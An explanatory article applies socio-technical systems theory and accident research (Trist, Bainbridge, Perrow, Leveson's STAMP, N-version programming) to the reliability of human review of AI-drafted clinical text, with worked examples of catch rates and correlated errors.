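# Socio-technical systems theory and the reliability of AI with a human in the loop

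## What a socio-technical system is and what a human in the loop does

A socio-technical system consists of people, machines, tasks and an organisation that produce an outcome together. Socio-technical theory, the study of such systems, grew out of research in British coal mines around 1950. *Socio-Technical Theory* (Abbas and Michael, 2023) describes it as an organisational theory that divides a work system into a social and a technical subsystem and seeks success through "joint optimisation", which means designing the two together. The theory now bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because many organisations let an AI system draft a letter, a diagnosis or a piece of software and have a person check the result before it takes effect. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop. Its reliability depends on the AI system, the person, how much time she has, what information she has,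 and how her earlier checks turned out.

### The longwall studies

In 1949 the British coal industry had just been nationalised and was doing badly. Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that productivity had not kept pace with mechanisation, miners were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. Eric Trist was a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, and his colleague Ken Bamforth had been a miner. Their 1951 paper, "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting", traced much of the trouble to how mine managers had organised the work around the machines.

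Before mechanisation, small teams dug coal from short faces, and each team did the whole job. The longwall method replaced this with one very long face and a fixed sequence of tasks spread over three shifts. According to the summary of the paper in Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, the men now worked far apart, and neither the teams nor their managers could see the whole task. Managers added layers of supervision. Efficiency rose, but so did blame, infighting and resistance, and the industry got less out of its equipment than it had expected.

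The 1951 paper dealt with conventional longwall working, so it could not show that the same machines would give better results if the work were organised differently. Trist and Bamforth knew of a new seam at Bamforth's old colliery where miners had gone back to self-managing groups, now with more mechanised equipment, and had high output and few accidents. The regional coal board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in print. Trist wrote that it did so because it feared the shift in power that autonomous groups would bring.

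*Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, later compared two longwall faces in the Durham coalfield. The faces were in the same seam at neighbouring pits and used the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other face, which the researchers called composite, 41 men formed a single team, rotated through tasks and shifts, and shared their earnings equally.

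| Measure | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Absence, share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Production cycles behind schedule | 69% | 5% |
| Working time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Weeks run without losing a day's cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output as share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

The difference was in who bore the consequences of bad work. On the conventional face, the cuttermen earned by the yard and lost no pay for coal they left for the next group to dig out. The fillers, who shovelled the coal, earned by the ton and set the roof supports without much thought for the pullers, who had to move the conveyor forward on the next shift. A quarter of all working time went on extra work that one group had made for another. Management paid for that work, so nobody had much reason to object to it. A group that finished early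 also couldn't get ahead, because the next task belonged to another group.

Two faces are a small sample, and the researchers chose them as the most extreme forms of organisation they had met. Pay, rotation and range of skills all changed together, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. The conventional face also had poorer haulage, and the 67 per cent figure is not adjusted for this, although the researchers attributed part of the haulage problem to managers repeatedly diverting labour to rescue late cycles. Trist later reported a 25 per cent gain in output for a pair of faces that he described as alike in everything but work organisation. Mechanisation alone did not break up the groups. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that the miners' autonomy outlasted new payment systems and new technologies, and ended only when management imposed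 full automation with surveillance.

The Tavistock researchers first spoke of finding the best "match" between the social and the technical system. Their colleague Fred Emery introduced the term "joint optimisation" in the 1960s, in connection with a project on industrial democracy in Norway. According to Trist, Emery argued that the two systems differ in kind, because the technical one follows the laws of natural science while the social one has purposes of its own. Neither can turn an input into an output without the other, so trying to get the best out of only one will leave the whole worse than it could be.

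Let *t* stand for the technical design, *s* for the social design and *R*(*t*, *s*) for the result. The principle holds when the effect of *t* depends on *s*, because the best machine for one organisation may then be the wrong one for another, and somebody has to choose the two together. In longwall mining, for example, the value of a cutting machine depended on whether the cuttermen had a reason to leave the face clean. If *R* were a plain sum, *f*(*t*) + *g*(*s*), engineers could choose the best machine and managers the best organisation separately. The principle does not provide a measure of *R*, and Trist listed the search for criteria of a good match among the remaining research tasks.

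Trist, Higgin and colleagues also wrote that when machines speed up one stage of a job more than the next, the social side of the work tends to suffer, which in turn affects the economic results. An AI system that drafts text in seconds for a person to read at normal speed seems to be an example of this uneven mechanisation.

### The person in the loop

Around 1960, Tavistock researchers began studying chemical plants and power stations. In Trist's account, the worker there now stood outside the technology, monitoring, interpreting and adjusting it. This took perceptual and conceptual skill more than manual skill. A reviewer, the person who checks an AI system's output, does similar work.

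In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use "human in the loop" for any arrangement in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. They distinguish three traditions. In aviation the person is there to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply data for further training. In the strict sense of the term, a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect.

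A hypothetical clinic that uses an AI system to draft replies to patients' messages could involve people in at least three ways.

- A doctor reads every draft and sends, edits or discards it. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense, and she can stop a single bad reply before it reaches anyone.
- The system sends its replies without waiting, while a nurse watches the stream and steps in when something looks wrong. Engineers often call this a human *on* the loop. The nurse can stop only what she notices in time.
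- The medical director looks at monthly totals of replies, complaints and emergency admissions. He cannot stop any individual reply, but he may see that advice on one drug goes wrong unusually often, a pattern that no doctor would find in her own inbox.

Some laws define oversight differently. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to monitor a system, intervene and override it.

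Whichever form the clinic picks, it has to distinguish reliability from safety. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its specified function, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the specification contains. Suppose the clinic has specified that every message gets an accurate answer to the patient's question within one working day. On Friday evening a man asks for a repeat prescription and adds that his chest hurts when he climbs stairs. He has a heart attack on Sunday, and on Monday morning he receives a correct, courteous reply about the prescription. The system met its specification, and more accurate drafts would not have helped him, though a rule for picking out urgent messages might have. Conversely, a system that fails to produce drafts for half the messages is unreliable, but it may do no harm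 if a doctor promptly answers those messages herself.

### The vocabulary of checking

Now suppose that the doctor reviews every draft. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether she can use ibuprofen for her back. In her last line, she mentions that her stools have been black for two days, a possible sign of internal bleeding. The doctor approves a draft that leaves out the stools and wrongly describes ibuprofen as fine to take. Combining it with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding.

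Approving the ibuprofen is a commission error, because she acted on a wrong machine output. Passing over the black stools is an omission error, because she failed to act when the machine did not prompt her. Both may come from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgement, but that depends on what she would have written without the draft. If she did not know about the interaction between the two drugs, she would have made the first error anyway, and the cause would be a gap in knowledge. Studies of automation bias therefore need to measure how people perform without the machine.

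Complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well. A doctor who has approved two hundred good drafts in a row may stop opening the patient's record and read only the first lines of each reply. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related "irony", that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Skimming would be sensible, not complacent, if only one draft in ten thousand contained a mistake and the mistakes were trivial.

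Suppose that 80 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. The error prevalence, the share of outputs reaching the reviewer that are wrong, is then 8 per cent. If the doctor detects and corrects 60 of the 80, her catch rate is 75 per cent. She may also make false corrections, which change a correct output into a wrong one. For example, a draft gives the patient's current warfarin dose, but the doctor remembers the dose from before last week's change and edits the draft to match. If she makes ten false corrections, the clinic sends out 30 wrong replies, 20 that she missed and 10 that she created, instead of the 80 it would have sent without her review.

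The number of edits is a poor measure of how many errors a reviewer catches. A doctor may soften the tone of every second draft and still catch none of the errors.

### Why generated text is harder to check

A classifier is a model that returns a label or a score. It might label the warfarin patient's message "routine". If the doctor reads the message and judges it "urgent", she can see at once that the two labels differ. Generative AI produces open-ended text, code or images, so she may have to judge perhaps 150 words instead of one label. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such output often has no single correct answer to check it against, and that it can contain hallucinations, which are false or invented content presented as fact. They add that these systems fail in new and unpredictable ways.

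Length alone makes a draft more likely to contain an error. If a draft makes eight factual claims, each is right 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, the whole draft is right only about 92 times in 100 (0.99^8). To find the faulty drafts, the doctor has to check all eight claims in each one. She could still miss what a draft leaves out. This one doesn't mention the black stools, and she will find that omission only by going back to the patient's message.

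Muddled prose in a colleague's letter often goes with muddled thinking, so it is reasonable to slow down when the writing gets clumsy. Generated text may not give readers this clue, because it can be equally fluent where it is right and where it is invented. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment, so it cannot show how much less often people catch errors when a system produces a paragraph instead of a label. A draft can also be easier to check than a bare score, because it can quote the laboratory value it rests on, which the doctor can then look up.

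Oversight is also harder to study because there is no single right answer. Two competent doctors will answer the same message differently, so when one of them rewrites a draft, an observer cannot easily tell whether the change corrects an error or reflects a preference.

AI agents carry out many steps on their own, which adds to these problems by giving people more to review. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who receive intermediate actions faster than they can meaningfully review them, and who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

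### Two tests of successful oversight

The clinic needs more than the 75 per cent catch rate to decide whether it should want this arrangement. It can compare how well the doctor and the AI system do together with how well each does alone. If the pair does no better than the AI system alone, the doctor's review takes time and improves nothing. If the pair does worse than the doctor alone, the AI system has made her work worse.

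An arrangement can pass either test and fail the other. In each of the three clinics below, again with invented numbers, the doctor and the AI system together send 30 wrong replies per 1,000 messages.

| | AI alone, wrong replies | Doctor unaided, wrong replies | Doctor checking AI, wrong replies | Better than AI alone? | No worse than doctor unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 80 | 20 | 30 | Yes | No |
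| Clinic B | 25 | 50 | 30 | No | Yes |
| Clinic C | 80 | 50 | 30 | Yes | Yes |

Clinic A has the doctor described earlier, who made 60 catches and 10 false corrections. Her checking removes most of the AI system's mistakes, but patients would have received fewer wrong replies if she had written them all herself. Clinic C has the same AI system and the same catch rate. The only difference is that its doctor would make more mistakes working alone than Clinic A's doctor would, so Clinic C passes and Clinic A fails. Researchers call Clinic C's result complementarity, which means that the person and the AI system together do better than either alone.

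In Clinic B, the doctor catches 10 of the AI system's 25 errors and adds 15 of her own, which leaves 30 wrong replies. A manager who compares this with the 50 wrong replies before AI is pleased, although sending the drafts unread would have left only 25.

Which test matters more depends on what the clinic would otherwise do. If it has too few doctors to write the replies and would otherwise send the drafts unreviewed, the comparison with the AI system alone matters more. If doctors write the replies now and the clinic is considering buying the system, it should look first at the comparison with the unaided doctor, then decide how many extra errors, if any, it would accept to save the doctors' time.

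Both tests, in this simple form, treat all wrong replies as equally serious. Suppose the 10 errors the doctor catches in Clinic B are missed signs of bleeding, and the 15 she adds are wrong appointment times. The clinic would then have good reason to keep her in the loop, even though she increases the total number of errors.

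## Theories of how systems of people and machines fail

Researchers who study accidents in power stations, aircraft and chemical plants usually look beyond one person's mistake. They ask what work the machine left for the person, how a fault in one place spread to another, and what the person could see when she made her decision. When a doctor approves a wrong draft written by an AI system, her manager could ask the same questions instead of calling it carelessness and telling her to read more closely. Most of these researchers' theories are older than generative AI, so applying them to this case takes some care.

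### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants and flight decks where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by in case it went wrong. Designers of such systems think of the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and also has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

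Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and sets it oscillating. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. She will also have to step in when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people learn how it behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would never acquire.

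Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engineers also install the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the operator cannot follow the computer's rules at its speed and, if human judgement is inadequate for the task, has no good basis for telling an acceptable decision from a bad one.

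Bainbridge's argument predicts that a reviewer of AI drafts will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer and as the reviewer writes less. The argument applies only in part, because a discharge letter does not change while the doctor reads it, and the doctor may know things about the patient that the AI system does not. Bainbridge also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But hospitals usually buy drafting systems to save time, so they may not want to give doctors the time that careful checking needs.

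Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. She thought that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators would get the least practice. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would then stop trusting it.

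In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) found similar difficulties in studies of programmers, writers and designers. Users moved from producing work to evaluating it. Writing prompts and adapting the output disrupted their usual workflow, and unrequested suggestions interrupted them. Easy tasks tended to get easier while hard ones got harder. Many of these difficulties stem from reduced situational awareness, the human-factors term for knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Programmers often have a hunch about where a bug is in code they wrote themselves, but with generated code they have to start from nothing. When shown many suggestions at once, some programmers only scanned them for familiar keywords. Simkute and colleagues also cite a concern that AI-written medical records may detach doctors from their patients' histories,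 which they then have to spend time piecing together.

Their review was looking for parallels with older research, so it was likely to find them. They acknowledge that other studies show large productivity gains.

Engineers used to divide work by listing what people do best and what machines do best. Bainbridge reported the objection that such a list ignores how the two fit together. In 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed treating the person and the machine as one "joint cognitive system" and judging it by how well the pair keeps control of a situation. Suppose a ward team decides at the bedside to stop a drug, and nobody types the decision into the record. A doctor writing the discharge letter herself would probably remember it. If she leaves the writing to an AI system that reads only the record, the letter may omit the decision even though she knew about it. Hollnagel and Woods's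 approach leaves the analyst to decide who and what belongs to the joint system, which in this case might have to include the nurse and the pharmacist.

It also makes human unpredictability look less like a defect. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), designers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although their procedures and machines would seldom work without it. For example, a doctor may usefully depart from routine by reading a draft twice because the patient looked worse than his chart suggested.

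### Complexity, coupling and the organisations that cope

Bainbridge was mainly concerned with a single operator and machine. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied larger systems in which small faults combine. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station and published the first edition of *Normal Accidents* in 1984. A later edition (Perrow, 1999) describes a tanker that grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place, and it lay closer to the surface than they indicated. Oil seeped through the gash into the pump room, where it thinned in the heat, and then past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew, perhaps not realising that oil was burning, sprayed the fire with water, which spread it further.

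Nobody had designed a connection between that part of the hull and the engine room. Perrow called this interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or that operators cannot understand in time. A system is tightly coupled if its processes cannot wait, its steps must follow a fixed order, and it has little slack. Its operators depend mostly on safeguards that designers built in beforehand. Perrow regarded accidents as inevitable, or "normal", in systems where complexity and coupling are both high. He added that this was "not a statement of frequency" and that such accidents are rare. Both properties are matters of degree, and even in very complex systems most interactions are simple and visible.

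Perrow distrusted added safeguards because a backup is one more part that can interact with the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

A doctor reading a draft that can wait until the afternoon is in a loosely coupled system. She can phone the pharmacist or write the letter herself, and Perrow's theory gives little reason to expect a disaster. This changes if the hospital connects the drafting system to software that orders medicines as soon as a draft appears, then adds a second AI system to check the first. The doctor's review provides slack only if the rest of the process waits for it, and now an error can reach the pharmacy before anyone reads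 the draft. She may also read less carefully because the second system raised no alarm.

Other researchers, many of them at Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which did dangerous work but seemed to have few serious accidents. Examples include aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, these researchers attribute the safety record to deferring to whoever has the relevant expertise, learning from failures, and shifting authority between the centre and the front line as the situation requires. Dulac and colleagues add two more factors from the same research: agreement that safety matters as much as performance, and heavy use of redundancy. Healthcare writers cite this work more often than Perrow's, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on a US health agency's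 patient-safety site.

Perrow's own book gives an example of learning from failures. In 1974 a TWA flight crashed into a mountain in Virginia after the crew misread a confusing map and the controllers' messages. United Airlines had already warned its pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting programme, which TWA lacked. In a hospital, a doctor who finds a wrong dose in a draft would need a similar way to warn everyone else who uses the system. The high-reliability view also suggests that she should be able to stop the system's use on her ward without asking a manager first.

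The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons as his case because none had ever detonated by accident, a record that seemed to favour the high-reliability view. He found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm, which was meant to protect the weapons, into an order to launch, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors headed for the runway until an officer drove out to stop them.

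Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. But the officer did stop the aircraft, and a supporter of the high-reliability view could count that as a success. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, objected that his group had described how certain organisations worked and never claimed that good organisation could prevent all accidents.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, among others, criticised Perrow's theory as too vague to test. Perrow provided no scale for complexity or coupling. If a plant that seems complex and tightly coupled runs safely for forty years, he can say that the accident has not happened yet. If it has an accident with one obvious cause, such as a neglected valve, his theory does not cover that kind of accident. High-reliability research has a similar weakness. Dulac and colleagues quote a definition by Karlene Roberts that counts an organisation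 as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They argue that hardly any organisation would fail this test, and that researchers should compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period. They say that landing on an aircraft carrier is rather dangerous by that measure.

The best defence of Perrow's theory is that it supports comparisons between systems. If two systems do similar work, the one with fewer hidden connections and more slack should have fewer accidents of the kind he described. The close calls Sagan studied also provide evidence, so researchers need not wait for a catastrophe to test the theory. Air traffic control seems to fit, because controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the airspace into sectors, so one mistake seldom spreads. Perrow himself had cited it as a system that became less complex and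 less tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the safe organisations in the high-reliability studies support his theory more than they contradict it.

They do not share Perrow's pessimism, though. They argue that he considered only redundancy as a way to make systems safer, when designers can also simplify a system or remove the hazard. Designers also don't need to foresee every accident, since a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink. For the hospital, this is an argument for cutting the automatic link to the pharmacy before paying for another checker.

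### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, analyzed accidents in terms of control. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* introduced her model, now known as STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Her later account, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), describes it as a feedback loop.

The controller in the loop may be a person, a computer program or a group of managers. It issues control actions, such as applying a brake or approving a letter, to keep a process within safe limits. It chooses these actions using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. For a person, this is a mental model. Feedback from the process updates the model. If feedback is wrong, late or missing, the model may no longer match reality, and an accident can happen even when every part has worked as designed.

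Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of a university's flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking. A real aircraft dips slightly at the nose as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not show this movement, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best remedy was to add the missing movement to the software, rather than buy stronger pedals or blame the pilots.

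In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. In Leveson's analysis, the protective devices did what their designers intended. One closed to keep liquid out of the exhaust system, which trapped gas in the reactor and raised the pressure. The operators turned up the heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone also believed that the liquid they were heating, ethylbenzene, could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once confirmed this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

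Leveson notes that managers seemed to rely on the operators to notice anything strange and stop the process, but did not give them the information or training to do so. A hospital that only tells its doctors to watch for AI mistakes would be doing much the same.

### A discharge summary, step by step

A discharge summary tells a patient's general practitioner (GP) what happened in hospital and what treatment should follow. In a hypothetical hospital, a language model drafts the summary from the patient's record, and a ward doctor must sign it before it goes out. Leveson's method for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps.

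The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is harm to a patient after he goes home, and one hazard is that his GP acts on a summary that misstates his medicines. The hospital therefore needs a constraint that the medicines in a signed summary must match what the ward team decided.

The analysts then draw the control structure. Managers control the doctor's work by setting rules and staffing. The doctor controls what leaves the ward by signing, editing or rejecting each draft, and the GP uses the summary to decide on treatment. The analysts also mark what information comes back to each controller.

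The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways that an action, or its absence, can create a hazard.

| What goes wrong with the control action | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The draft fails to mention that the team stopped a blood thinner, and the doctor does not add it |
| The controller takes it when it is unsafe | The doctor signs a draft that lists the stopped drug as current |
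| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doctor signs before a blood test comes back, and the result changes the treatment |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Managers require a second reader after a software update, but drop the rule before any complicated cases arrive |

The last row applies only to actions that continue over time. A signature happens in an instant, so that row's example is a rule set by managers. Context matters in every row, because signing a draft is usually the right thing to do.

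Finally, the analysts ask why a competent doctor would sign the wrong draft. For each responsibility, Leveson and Thomas identify what the controller must know, then what feedback would provide that information. In their aircraft example, an anti-skid brake needs wheel speed readings to detect that the plane is skidding. The same reasoning exposes several gaps at the hospital.

| The doctor's responsibility | Feedback she needs | What she gets at this hospital |
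|---|---|---|
| Correct false statements | The entry in the record behind each statement | The draft alone, unless she searches the record |
| Add what is missing | A list of recent drug changes and pending tests | Nothing beside the draft |
| Decide how closely to read | Error counts for similar cases | Her own impression of past drafts |
| Learn from what she has signed | News of mistakes found after discharge | An occasional phone call |

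Suppose the team stopped the blood thinner on Tuesday because the patient was bleeding, but the draft summary still lists it when the doctor signs on Friday. Two weeks later, the GP notices the discrepancy, stops the drug and corrects his own records, but does not tell the hospital. The doctor doesn't hear about the error, so she counts the draft as another success and may read the next one a little faster. Her complacency would then come partly from the missing feedback. Managers don't see the error either, because their report shows only that she signed every summary on time.

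The hospital could ask a pharmacist to compare a sample of signed summaries with the records and send the results to both the doctor and her managers. This would provide some of the missing feedback, but it would take some of the pharmacist's time. If the pharmacist instead checked every summary before it went out, the doctor might start to rely on the pharmacist, which is the problem Perrow worried about.

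### Extending the theories to AI

*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) draws on these older theories to analyse 48 reports about a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Macrae coded the contributing factors and grouped them into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The framework is called SOTEC, after their initials.

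At the hypothetical hospital, an analyst might put the link to the pharmacy under "structural", the doctor's workload under "organisational" and the model's omissions under "technological". The hospital's ignorance of its own error rate would be an epistemic problem, and a ward where doctors cannot admit that they signed without reading would be a cultural one. The headings make it harder to blame only the doctor or the software, but a framework built from a single crash cannot show how common each source of risk is. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) extended the framework to healthcare AI and added sources of resilience that may counter the risks. This addition brings it closer to high-reliability research, which also studies what keeps systems safe.

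Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, follow an error through time. Their pathway begins with a weakness in the data or design, which shows itself in the AI system's output. People then accept, question or ignore the output, their response changes a decision about care, and the patient may or may not come to harm. At the hypothetical hospital, an out-of-date drug list would lead to a wrong draft, then a signature, a repeat prescription and a bleed. The hospital can place a check at each transition and name someone responsible for it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, likewise list traceable responsibilities among the lessons of past disasters that AI developers have yet to learn. (AUC is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy.)

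Each stage needs its own measurement, because an error at one stage may not reach the next. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. The number of bad outputs would have been a poor measure of harm to patients, and the trial result alone would not have shown that harmful advice reached the final documentation.

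### Finding hazards and estimating rates

Some evidence suggests that a systems analysis can find hazards that an older method overlooks. Leveson reports a comparison at a fertiliser plant between STPA, a systems analysis, and HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The HAZOP team had produced 436 actions before the plant opened, but missed a problem with a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that did not know about the fire identified the problem with less than half the people and time. This is encouraging, but it is only one plant, and the test case was an incident that HAZOP had already missed, so HAZOP could not have done better on it. Leveson also developed the method she recommends, and she says that more comparisons are needed.

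None of these theories predicts how many wrong summaries will leave the hospital. STAMP defines risk by how well controls enforce the safety constraints, and does not assign a probability to failure. Sebin and Karaman Sebin say that the evidence cannot yet support a general estimate of harm from clinical AI, because reports of adverse events rarely come with data on how often people used the systems.

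Traditional reliability engineering does produce such numbers, by estimating how often each part fails and combining the results. Leveson and Thomas explain that this works only if the parts operate independently and behave the same way together as they do alone. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A doctor and a drafting system are even less likely to meet these conditions, because the doctor may read less carefully after a run of good drafts, and the cases the AI system gets wrong may mislead her too. The hospital therefore cannot multiply the supplier's error rate for the software by the share of errors that doctors miss elsewhere and assume the result will hold on its own wards.

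## Calculating what a human check adds

Some simple arithmetic shows which numbers a hospital needs from its own wards. Let *p* be the error prevalence, *d* the catch rate and *c* the false-correction rate, meaning the share of correct drafts that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. After review, the share of outputs that are wrong is

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors she adds.

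Suppose a doctor catches 70 per cent of wrong drafts (*d*) and spoils 2 per cent of correct ones (*c*). If the AI system gets 10 per cent of drafts wrong (*p*), her review reduces the error rate to 4.8 per cent. The hospital then buys a system that gets only 2 per cent wrong. If she works as before, her review now raises the error rate to 2.56 per cent, because she misses errors in 0.6 per cent of all drafts and introduces them in 1.96 per cent. Review reduces the number of errors only if *p* is above *c*/(*c* + *d*), which for this doctor is about 2.8 per cent.

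At Clinic B in the earlier table, the doctor's check added more errors than it removed. She caught 10 of 25 wrong replies and spoiled 15 of 975 correct ones, so her break-even point was 3.7 per cent, above the AI system's error rate of 2.5 per cent.

The break-even point depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false correction, the break-even point falls to *c*/(*c* + 10*d*), or about 0.3 per cent for the first doctor, and checking the better system becomes worthwhile.

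The formula holds only if the doctor corrects every error she catches. She may notice that a dose is wrong and replace it with another wrong dose. If she corrects only 80 per cent of the errors she detects, she removes 56 per cent of the system's errors rather than 70, and the first system's error rate falls to 6.2 per cent instead of 4.8. A study that records only whether reviewers flagged an error will therefore make review look better than it is.

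### When the reviewer and the machine fail together

The formula needs no assumption about independence as long as *d* comes from wrong drafts that this doctor actually reviewed, but it does need one if *d* is estimated from her general competence. If she gets 10 per cent of messages wrong when she answers them herself, she can be expected to miss 10 per cent of the AI system's errors only if the messages it gets wrong are no harder for her than the rest.

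Software engineers once made a similar assumption. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them fail at once is tiny. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of a program written by students at two American universities. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

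Six of the 27 program versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. One version from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one version from the University of California at Irvine also failed on every one of those tests.

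The students had found the same things difficult. For example, the program had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. Points on a line form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two. As far as anyone knew, the students had not copied from each other, and the two universities were on opposite sides of the country.

Most of the students had less than a year of professional experience, and the programs were short. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of inaccurate statements about their work.

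Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how separate work can lead to shared failures. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Two programmers chosen at random will both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

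The first part is the value expected under independence. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

The same reasoning applies to the doctor and the AI system. Suppose a clinic receives 900 easy messages and 100 hard ones, and that the doctor and the AI system, working separately, each get 2 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones wrong. Each makes 58 errors in total. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about three messages, but they are both wrong on about 16, nearly all of them hard. The doctor gets 5.8 per cent of all messages wrong, but 28 per cent of those the AI system gets wrong. This overlap is not automation bias, because she has not yet seen the AI system's drafts.

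Adding checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, which used a made-up but plausible spread of difficulty, it took 17 software versions to reach the failure rate that five independent versions would have reached. Adding checkers can also increase errors. If 60 per cent of doctors would misjudge a certain case, the majority of a five-doctor panel will misjudge it 68 per cent of the time.

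A human check helps more if the checker finds different cases difficult than the AI does. A covariance then replaces the variance in the formula, and it is small if the cases that are hard for one are not especially hard for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in this way and found that developing versions by different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. The methods probably have to differ a lot, since Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers worked would do little to prevent shared faults.

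A person and a language model differ more than two programming students do. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than one model's errors did from another's. This is a reason to prefer a human checker to a second AI system. But the paper also cites mammogram research in which lesions that radiologists found difficult were difficult for AI too. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, and may have picked up some of their mistakes.

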